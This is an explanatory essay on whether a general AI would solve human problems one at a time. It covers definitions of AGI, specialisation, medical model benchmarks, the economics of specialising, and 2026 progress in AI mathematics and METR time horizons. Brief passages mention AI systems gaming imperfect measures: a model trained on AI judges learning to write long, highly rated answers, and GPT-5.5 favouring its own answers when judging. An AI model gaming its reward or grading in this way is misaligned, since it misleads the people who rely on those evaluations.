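# Whether a General AI Would Solve Human Problems One at a Time, and What That Would Mean for the Economy and Society

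## What does the claim say, and what does it assume?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's. Earlier AI systems mostly did one thing each, such as playing chess. Several large companies want to build a system that can do everything people do, and some of their leaders expect it to help with problems as different as cancer and the nature of time. Economists have begun to work out how it would affect growth and wages. People still disagree about whether it would solve such problems, and how quickly.

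The simplest version of the argument starts with an AI that can do every task as well as people can. Its developers pick one task, train the AI further on it, and give it better tools and more computing capacity until it outperforms everyone. Then they pick another. Human problems consist of tasks, so the AI solves one problem after another, and people end up far better off.

The argument rests on four premises, any of which could fail:

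1. An AI reaches parity on every task: it performs each one as well as skilled people do.
2. Developers can specialise the AI on each task until it beats people.
3. People can take up problems separately, without having to solve them all together.
4. The solved problems add up to large gains for people.

The argument depends on premise 2 more than it may seem to. Nobody can cure Alzheimer's disease today, so an AI that only matched people at curing it would fail too. Such an AI would provide more of the work people already do, at a lower price. That could be very valuable, since a million extra researchers of ordinary ability might find what the present ones have missed. But the argument is that AI would solve problems nobody has been able to solve, and that requires an AI that is better than people, or at least so plentiful that it doesn't need to be better.

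### The terms, in a hospital

A task is a single unit of work with a recognisable result, such as reading a chest scan or turning a patient who cannot move. A job is a bundle of tasks given to one worker, together with the work of connecting them. A radiologist reads scans, but also decides which scan a patient needs, argues with a surgeon about an unclear shadow, and notices when two reports contradict each other. A problem is something people want solved, and it usually involves several jobs. In sepsis, for example, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. To reduce deaths from it, a hospital needs nurses who spot the early signs, a laboratory that returns results quickly, a doctor who chooses the right drug, and somebody to bring it to the patient.

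An AI has parity at reading chest scans when it finds and misses about as much as skilled radiologists do. Specialisation means adapting a general system to one task, for instance by training it on the hospital's old scans, connecting it to patients' records, or letting it compute for longer on difficult images. Compute is the computing capacity available to train and run AI systems. A task is automated when a machine does it and no worker does. The hospital decides whether to automate, and it might own a system with parity for years but still pay radiologists to read scans because of the law, the cost or its patients' wishes.

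AI researchers seem to see a large gap between automating tasks and automating jobs. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 of them about two milestones. The first was the year when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second was full automation of labour, when somebody could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents put the second milestone much later, with even odds only after 122 years, although the two should, read literally, arrive at nearly the same time because an occupation consists of tasks. A larger survey in 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), found the same pattern, with medians of 2047 for every task and 2116 for all labour.

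Those dates are now outdated. Between 2022 and 2023 alone, the forecast for every task moved 13 years earlier and the one for all labour moved 48 years earlier, but the gap between them has persisted. The respondents may have been inconsistent when the wording changed. Or many of them may believe that a job contains something that no list of its tasks would include. In that case, premise 1 could be entirely true and the hospital could still need its radiologists.

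### Where the idea comes from

Defining machine intelligence by paid work is an older idea than the companies now trying to build such machines. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in 2005, under which a machine has human-level intelligence when it can do the things people do for pay. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ranks this test as harder than having a robot enrol at a university and earn a degree. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gives a somewhat different origin for the term AGI. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that it caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI". A chess program could beat Garry Kasparov and do nothing else, he said, so people began to ask for an AI that could do everything.

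The slogan behind the argument comes from Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and pitched it to investors with a two-step plan. McDowell (2026) reports how Hassabis recalled it at Stanford: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." Solving intelligence meant building AGI, and "everything else" meant the big questions in science and medicine, though Hassabis now includes productivity and much more. The favourite example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which some three million researchers use. Hassabis describes AlphaFold as a specialised hybrid that borrows many ideas from general systems. It is an imperfect precedent for premise 2 because DeepMind built it without having an AGI to specialise, and in the same conversation Hassabis put AGI at around 2030. AlphaFold therefore shows that step two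 can begin before step one is finished, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when somebody applies a finished general system to one problem.

The best-known economic definition of AGI is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, quoted in *Pathways to AGI* (2026), describes an AI that can "match human performance at all tasks", which is almost exactly premise 1. OpenAI's definition is stronger in that a system must outperform people to count as AGI, which makes premise 2 true by definition for most paid work. It is weaker in that "most" could leave out much of the hospital's work, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) objects that nobody has said which tasks qualify or how many would be enough.

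OpenAI itself now relies less on the definition. When Altman (2026) restated the company's aims in *Our principles* in April, he kept the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but left out the definition. Euronews (2026) read the document as a move away from AGI and towards making the technology more widely available. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that the exact threshold of human parity is moot because machines and people specialise in such different things.

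The definition of AGI matters here because the argument starts from parity with humans. The choice of definition can also change whether the same system counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definitions considered, only those based on performance supported the claim. Definitions based on psychological testing or the speed of learning did not, and the claim could not be settled under the economic ones without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, so the exact result deserves some caution, but the disagreement among the definitions is clear from their wording.

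### Which tasks count

Readers are most likely to disagree without noticing about what "every task" includes. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) covers the mental abilities of a well-educated adult and deliberately leaves out physical skills and specialised economic know-how. An AI could meet that standard and talk sensibly about sepsis, yet be unable to turn a patient in bed or do a specialist's work. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo instead counts all economically valuable work, including physical work that computers would do by controlling machines.

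Restrepo even includes work that seems to call for a human being, such as therapy, on the assumption that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. An AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available might win over most people who now insist on a human. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give athletes as a counterexample, because spectators pay to see people struggle and no amount of compute can supply that. The 2023 survey avoided the issue with an instruction to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. In a hospital, the hard case might be sitting with someone who is dying. Premise 1 may never come true if that counts as a task. Otherwise, premise 1 is easier to satisfy, but premise 4 has to allow for some work that stays with people.

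The list of tasks also changes over time. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal pointed out in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024) that machines have probably taken over more than four-fifths of the work people did in 1800, and people found other things to do. So an AI that could do every task in today's hospital might not be able to do the new tasks that a hospital full of such AIs would create.

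### Already able, or able to learn

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI partly by whether the AI can already do tasks or can learn to do them. They prefer the learning definitions, and would measure an AI by how fast it picks up new skills. An AI that can already do everything could cover any hospital shift on the day it arrives, while one that can learn everything would, like a gifted trainee, first need cases to practise on and somebody to catch its mistakes.

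Sutskever describes to Patel a system that starts as a trainee, like a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old who knows little and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. It would go through a period of trial and error in each job. He argues that "a human being is not an AGI" if the term means being able to do everything at once, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go.

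If the AI can already do every task, premise 1 is true from the start, and specialisation improves abilities it already has. If the AI has to learn, reaching parity with people on a task and specialising in it are the same process. The AI reaches parity on a task and keeps improving, so there may never be a time when it is level with people at everything. "One at a time" also becomes more literal, because somebody has to choose what the AI learns next and find the material for it.

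Patel suggested that copies of one model could learn different jobs at once and pool what they learned, which human workers cannot do. The result would be a single model able to do every job, which would narrow the difference. This depends on an AI that keeps learning after its release, a problem that Hassabis told Kantrowitz "has not been cracked yet" at Davos in early 2026, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*. Some definitions remove the distinction by counting learning as one of the tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes one that requires an AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all mental work, including learning new skills.

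### Possible, or worth the cost

Restrepo defines AGI by what is possible. For each type of work, α is the amount of compute needed to do one unit of it. If no amount would be enough, α is infinite. AGI exists once α is finite for every type of work, however large α may be.

Suppose a radiologist costs a hospital $30 per scan and an AI needs $300 worth of compute to read one equally well. Restrepo's condition holds for this task, but the hospital keeps its radiologist because the AI costs more. If the work takes α units of compute at a price of p per unit, and a person costs w for the same work, the machine is cheaper only when α × p is less than w. The price p depends on what else the compute could do. If a drug company will pay more for it, the hospital has to match that price or go without. Restrepo therefore expects that people may keep some tasks that machines could perform.

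Automating a task can remain too expensive long after it becomes possible. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already handle, in which people remained cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That analysis covers only vision, so it is a weak guide to what a general system would cost. Specialising an AI adds a further cost. Extra training on chest scans costs little per scan when spread over millions of them, but training for an operation that surgeons perform a dozen times a year might never pay for itself.

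The argument has a weak form, in which enough compute could solve any problem but possibly at a price nobody would pay, and a strong form, in which solving the problem is worth the money. The strong form requires much more than parity. It also makes premise 3 harder to defend, because problems that are otherwise separate still compete for the same compute.

### Who accepts it, and who doubts which part

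Hassabis comes closest to holding all four premises. Altman also expects prosperity, especially from new science, but qualifies premise 4 by adding that governments may need new economic models if everyone is to share in it. Restrepo assumes premise 1 and works out what follows. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the generality that premise 1 relies on but are enthusiastic about premise 2. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a sceptical essay from 2023, argues against premise 1 because much of what experts know is unwritten. It also suggests that some problems may be too hard for intelligence alone, which would weaken premise 2. Its list of technical failures, which includes self-driving cars, is now badly dated, but its case against premise 4, that slow sectors and reluctant institutions hold back the gains, does not depend on that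 list. Premise 3 has fewer direct critics, but *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) found AI improving gradually across a wide range of text-based tasks, which fits poorly with the idea that problems would be solved one at a time. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, doubts the timing in premise 4 more than the premise itself. Growth may well accelerate, Jones argues, but "weak links", the necessary tasks that machines have not yet taken over, would delay the large gains. Thompson and colleagues ask who would receive those gains, and are much less confident than Restrepo that workers would be among them.

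## If an AI matches people at every task, can it be made better than them at each?

There is no particular reason why an AI that matches people at a task should stop improving there. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is not good at chess compared with a computer, and writing a program that beats him is no longer hard. Goldfeder and colleagues use this example to argue that human intelligence is narrower than it feels. It also supports premise 2, that developers can specialise an AI on each task until it beats people, because it shows that the best human performance can lie far below what is possible. Chess is an unusually favourable case, though, because the rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a computer can play millions of games against itself.

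An AI that matched the best person at every task would already surpass every individual overall, since nobody is a leading radiologist, pharmacologist and statistician at once. A hospital that needs all three for a difficult sepsis case has to bring people together and rely on them to understand each other. But the AI would still read a scan no better than the best radiologist does, and Premise 2 requires it to be better than people at each individual task.

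### From equal to better

The obvious way to make the AI better than people at a task is to train it further on examples of that task, such as a hospital's old scans. If the examples include only what radiologists wrote at the time, the model learns to write what radiologists write, mistakes included, and probably won't become much better than they are. It can learn to see things the radiologists missed if the examples also include what a biopsy later showed.

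Reinforcement learning goes further by rewarding results instead of imitating people. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds that scored well more likely. In *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 medical tests, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) gave a small model some preliminary training of this sort, with scores based on checks of calculations, checks of multiple-choice answers, and grades from another AI. The best-known large-scale use is by OpenAI, which built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. By that account, 18 months of progress came entirely from reinforcement learning and other training added afterwards.

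Developers can also let the same model compute for longer on each attempt. Warner and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss 120b, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort. More effort raised its win rate slightly, from 0.577 to 0.587. Win rate is roughly the average share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. Models also tended to reason longest on the questions they got wrong, presumably because those were the hardest.

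Running many copies helps most where somebody can check the answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of success and five hundred give more than 99%. Without a check, about one of the hundred answers is right, and nobody can tell which. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent and the chance of success is lower than the formula gives.

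An AI with the same judgement as a person can provide a better service by working faster. If it understands no more than a doctor but reads fifty times as fast, it can get through a doctor's yearly reading in about a week. Doctors treating sepsis have only hours, so choosing the right drug sooner improves treatment, even if a doctor would have chosen the same one.

The last route is the pooling that Patel suggested to Sutskever. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a version from Beren Millidge, who writes about AI, in which a central model absorbs the lessons of specialised agents in batches. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day, 250 days a year, for 30 years reads 375,000 in total. Copies of an AI in a thousand hospitals, each reading 400 scans a day, would together read more than that every day. But pooling won't be possible until models can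 keep learning after their release.

### Whether generality gets in the way

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, first argue for specialised systems on the grounds that resources are limited. The capacity and computation a system uses for some tasks are not available for others. An animal that can live anywhere has traits suited to many environments but never the ideal combination for one of them, and the researchers expect the same of AI.

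Goldfeder and colleagues support this with the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Averaged over all possible problems, every method of optimisation does equally well, so a method that is better on some problems must be worse on others. The theorem is true, but it seems to prove less here than they want. Almost all possible problems have no pattern in them, such as predicting which medical scans were labelled "ill" by coin toss, and people don't need an AI to solve those. The tasks people care about share a lot of structure, including language, logic and the physical world, and the theorem doesn't rule out one system being good at all of them.

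Negative transfer is a more practical worry. When developers train one model on many tasks, training for each task adjusts the same internal numbers, so an adjustment that helps with one task can make the model worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that similar tasks can also help each other. Their main example of a specialist is AlphaFold, whose designers chose its architecture, data and training solely to predict protein structures. They think it very unlikely that an AI for both proteins and laundry would beat a specialist at either, unless it had in effect become several specialists inside. Many current models work somewhat like that, since they send each query through only part of the network. But this exception makes the claim hard to refute, because any general system that beat the specialists could be counted as several specialists itself.

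In any case, developers can easily work around negative transfer by copying a general model, training one copy on proteins and another on laundry, and keeping the original. Negative transfer is therefore a good reason to specialise, and it doesn't count against premise 2.

In December 2025, Hassabis wrote on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well in every environment that a computer could simulate. A general one, in Hassabis's sense, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks human brains can do this. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that brains never have enough time or memory, so in practice people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems and don't notice the rest.

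The two sides disagree more about what "general" should mean than about what developers should do. If Hassabis is right, a general system can learn any task once developers supply the resources, while if LeCun is right, developers have to build a specialist for each task. Either way, they concentrate resources on one task at a time. Hassabis could even accept Goldfeder and colleagues' measure, speed of learning, which avoids testing an AI on an endless list of tasks. The practical question is whether a general system gives developers a head start.

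### General and specialised models in medicine

Medicine is a good test case because developers have built many medical models and researchers have compared them with general ones. Warner and colleagues tested 61 models. On the questions with checkable answers, the general model Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with a win rate of 0.663, ahead of the best medical model, Baichuan M3, at 0.598.

That result doesn't count against specialising, however, because the best general models were also larger or newer. A fairer test compares each medical model with the general model from which its developers started:

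| General model | Win rate | Medical version | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | MedGemma 4B | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | MedGemma 27B | 0.502 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | Baichuan M3 | 0.598 |

Medical training helped both of Google's Gemma models. Baichuan M3 gained nothing on these questions, but on open-ended ones it scored 0.568 to its base model's 0.516. So specialising usually improved a model, though not by enough to match a much stronger general one. Warner and colleagues expect that a medical version of the strongest general model would do better still, but they didn't test one, and that is the case that matters most for premise 2. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found most medical models no better than several general ones, but warns against concluding that medical training is useless, because the models also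 differed in age and scale.

The benefit depends on the task. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* found that MedGemma beat much larger general models at interpreting medical images, and the computing cost of its 4B version was a five-hundredth of the most expensive competitor's. MedGemma lost only a little of its general ability. But in *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), which used photographs of wounds that the models had not seen, neither version of MedGemma did better than plain Gemma 3. ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, ahead of all the medical models. This may be because the wound questions required deciding on care as well as interpreting a picture. *PsychiatryBench* similarly found that MedGemma was strong at classifying specific disorders and weaker at planning their treatment.

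Specialisation can also mean engineering the system around a model. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They showed 149 American physicians pairs of answers to 620 real questions from the physicians' own specialties, without naming the systems. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points above its loss rate. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points below its loss rate. OpenEvidence's lead was widest, at 39 points, on the quality of its sources.

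The survey's results call for caution because OpenEvidence ran it, the questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and only about 1% of the physicians contacted completed the evaluation. Feng and colleagues discuss another study, with 12 graders and questions from doctors using ChatGPT, in which general models beat specialised tools, including OpenEvidence. In each study, the kind of tool whose users had supplied the questions did better, perhaps because doctors ask a tool what they already know it answers well. However, OpenEvidence also won on a separate set of questions, by a smaller margin.

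A hospital might not have to choose between general and specialist models. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the two together outperformed either kind alone on three clinical decisions. This combination would suit a general AI that could call on specialised tools.

Most of these studies compare AI systems with each other, whereas premise 2 is about beating people. *From Small to Large* (2026) included human scores and found current reasoning models at expert level on two medical benchmarks. All 14 models it tested, even the small MedGemma 4B, passed the 60% mark on questions from the American medical licensing exam. Answering exam questions is very different from working in a hospital, so the medical evidence supports only a modest form of premise 2, which is that extra training and engineering usually make a good system somewhat better at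 medical work, and that strong general models are a good starting point.

### The objection from learning on the job

Even if specialising works, somebody has to do it for every task. In his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel took this as a sign that something was missing. AI companies were paying other firms to build practice environments in which a model could learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every piece of software before they start work. Patel argued that if AI models would soon learn on the job, this preparation was pointless, and if they wouldn't, AGI was not close.

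Patel illustrated the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point. The model would have to learn how that laboratory prepares its slides, and the next task there would need another round of training, while a person does a hundred such things a day. He argued that workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their job, and that robotics has the same difficulty. People learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, but developers have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach an AI to pick up dishes.

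The choice Patel offers is too stark, because a company might reasonably teach its model Excel now, while customers will pay for it, even if it expects models to learn on the job in two years. Patel accepts that it makes sense to train common skills once and share them among all copies. He replies that most jobs also need a lot of knowledge specific to one company, and this seems right.

The objection about cost applies more to present systems than to the AI in the argument. An AI that matched people at every task would also match them at learning new ones. Specialising it would then cost about as much as training a new colleague, and every copy could use what it learned. If an AI lacks that ability, developers have to pay to specialise it for each task separately, and many tasks may not be worth the money.

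### How many tasks are worth specialising?

Suppose there are 10,000 tasks, and making an AI better than people at the k-th most valuable one is worth $1 billion divided by k. The top task is then worth $1 billion, the tenth $100 million and the 200th $5 million. If specialising the AI costs $5 million per task, developers break even on the 200th and ignore the 9,800 less valuable tasks.

The first n tasks together are worth $1 billion × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). The sum in brackets is about 5.88 for 200 tasks and 9.79 for all 10,000, so specialising an AI for the first 2% of tasks captures about 60% of the value. If the cost per task falls by 90% to $500,000, specialising is worthwhile for 2,000 tasks and the share rises to about 84%. Developers spend $1 billion in total in both cases. The cost would have to fall to $100,000 per task to make specialising worthwhile for the last of the 10,000.

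These results depend heavily on assuming that a few tasks are worth far more than the rest. If the same total value were spread evenly, each task would be worth about $979,000. Developers would then specialise the AI for none of the tasks if doing so cost $5 million each, and for all of them if it cost $500,000. Patel's macrophage story suggests that much ordinary work is closer to this even spread, with huge numbers of small tasks that are each worth too little to justify the cost of training. For such work, a gradual fall in that cost might have little effect for years before making specialisation worthwhile for nearly all the tasks.

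### Why Patel changed his mind

In November 2026, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In 2025, he had found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover how to make AI learn like people.

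Mathematics did most to persuade Patel. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Critics rightly pointed out that there was little evidence it could ask deep questions of its own, but Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, whereas AI companies mainly want to know which changes make a model better, and they can measure that. Progress has often come from connecting existing ideas. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

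He also points to signs that AI is already speeding up the work. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led over 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Among the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most, daily use rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 during the summer, though that figure doesn't measure results.

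Patel has not withdrawn his older objection. Later in the month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that AI was still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. But he now believes that developers can specialise AI in one task, AI research, and that this will produce systems that learn everything else much more easily. In the example above, success at that one task would make the other 9,999 easier to learn.

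Others doubt that last step. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that AI will be superhuman at some of the engineering within a few years, which will make experiments far easier, but does not expect models that are "dramatically different in nature". In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, two forecasters disagree on the timing. Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Patel makes a good case that AI will speed up research whose results can be measured, but a weaker case that this will lead to a system that learns as flexibly as a new employee. Nobody has built such a system, and it may need an idea that the measurements don't reward.

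### Where specialisation stops working

Some tasks have a ceiling on performance. Nobody can be better at noughts and crosses than a careful child, because a player who makes no mistakes never loses. If radiologists recognise a certain fracture 99 times in 100, a perfect AI can do better only on the remaining one. Predicting whether a patient will survive sepsis has a limit too, because the outcome depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. An AI at the ceiling could still be faster or cheaper than people. Tests have ceilings too, which can make a task look finished when there is still room to improve. Warner and colleagues describe one older set of medical questions as mostly saturated, but models averaged only about 24% on the hardest test with checkable answers in their collection.

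Other tasks have no clear measure of success. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answered, argued that the hard part of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't satisfy by cheating. Patel replied that AI research has plenty of good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. That answer is fairly convincing for AI research but much less so for mathematical ideas or medical advice. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, have discussed how it can take a century to verify a conceptual breakthrough.

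Experts disagree about the quality of medical advice. When two physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues rated the same pair of answers, their agreement beyond chance was between 23% and 38% on four of the criteria and only 9% on how easy an answer was to verify. They also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. AI judges are cheaper, but they ranked the systems differently from the physicians, although they generally agreed on which was best. GPT-5.5 noticeably favored its own answers, and its rankings correlated negatively with the physicians'. A developer who used such judges for reinforcement learning might end up with a model that writes long answers and gets high ratings from other models.

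Some tasks have little data to learn from. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found models stronger in common fields such as emergency medicine than in niche surgical ones, and suggests the likely reason is the amount of training material. A general AI would start with an advantage on such tasks, since it could apply what it knew about anatomy and other operations. Pooling cases would also help. If surgeons in each of 500 hospitals perform an operation a dozen times a year, copies of one AI could learn from 6,000 cases a year, while each surgeon learns from a few. But if doctors have seen a disease in only forty people, the AI would have only those forty cases too, and to do better than the doctors it would have to work out from the rest of biology what those cases don't show.

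## In what order would problems be solved?

An AI could solve one problem after another in two ways. In a sequence, developers choose a problem, put people and compute to work on it until it is solved, and then move on to the next. In a broad rise, they keep improving one general system, which gets better at many things together and solves problems roughly from easiest to hardest, whether or not anyone chose them. Premise 3, that people can take up problems separately, could be true in both cases, but it matters more in a sequence, where someone has to decide whether to work on sepsis before Alzheimer's disease.

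If AI solves problems one at a time, we should see a series of large, expensive efforts, each tailored to one problem. If its abilities rise broadly, one ordinary procedure should solve many unrelated problems at modest cost, and each new model should do better even on tasks nobody trained it for.

The dates when problems are solved are a weaker guide to an AI's progress than they seem. Suppose an AI's chance of proving a conjecture in one attempt rises smoothly over a year from 0.01% to 1%, and its developers can make 100 independent attempts. Their chance of getting at least one proof rises from 1% to 63%. Outsiders would see almost no solved conjectures for most of the year and then a burst of them, even though the AI's ability improved smoothly.

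### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics offers the best evidence about the order, because AI solved dozens of well-known open problems there within a few months. The first results look like separate achievements. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, according to The Decoder. By July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the model Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, the claim that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) lists it as the only one of Stephen Smale's eighteen "problems for the next century" that AI had helped to resolve by August. Two more conjectures, one of them 153 years old, were resolved on 23 and 30 July, and OpenAI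 published ten results together on 1 August, according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September looks much more like a step in a sequence. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the question for 88 hours and found that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In August, Understanding AI had noted that OpenAI's attempts on the Millennium problems, which include this one, had failed. A better model or a bigger effort could explain the later success, but it is hard to know how much each contributed.

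On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Each result took on average three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out thousands of agents per problem. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, all the attempts together took about 12,000 hours. Run one after another, they would have taken 500 days, so OpenAI must have run many of them at the same time.

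OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions covered about 6% of the problems it had tried. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs, and fourteen others had needed repairs. Even so, one cheap procedure made progress on hundreds of problems across the subject, as we would expect from a broad rise.

The most striking result in the release was progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which places all the interesting zeros of a certain function on a single line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. Mathematicians had excluded zeros from only a sliver of the strip around that line, and OpenAI's model excluded them from a quarter of it. OpenAI acknowledged that this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it used far more than three hours of compute. In November,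 Alpöge and Anthropic's internal models proved the whole hypothesis. It seems that models now solve many ordinary open problems at once as they improve, while the hardest problems still benefit from a concentrated effort, at least until a later model can solve them routinely.

The October papers also show how closely connected problems can be. One paper answers Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Mathematicians can state each problem and check its solution separately, as premise 3 requires, but solving it may require work on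 other problems.

### The count of solved problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, then counts how many of the top 100 have been solved. This reduces the risk of cherry-picking successes. Mathematicians and AI resolved 32 of the 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

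The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which is loosely related to how deep or useful it is. Famous problems also attract more attempts, so the count partly reflects which problems the companies chose to work on. Most of AI's results on the top 300 problems were not counterexamples, contrary to a common suspicion. Counterexamples made up a fifth of them, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share for AI, 21%, in the October release.

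The count of 32 problems is weaker evidence that AI solved them simultaneously. If each had taken 88 hours, like Navier–Stokes, one team could have solved them all back to back in 117 days. The October release is better evidence because of its low cost per problem. It also matters that rival companies were working at the same time. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes how Anthropic released another major result, in computer science, days after the Riemann proof.

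### How fast abilities rise

Outside mathematics, the best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI then attempts each task several times. If p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, METR fits a curve of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects the AI's ability and β reflects how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, so log₂ t = α/β. For GPT-4 it was about four minutes.

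The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026), which means it grew a little more than threefold per year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year. It also reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

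METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure time horizons come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the AI is compared with a capable newcomer who lacks the background of a regular employee. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an AI can do 27 hours of anybody's work. A horizon also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third and always failed on another third.

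METR's time horizon trend seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) objects that equal multiples of the time horizon don't mean equal progress. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

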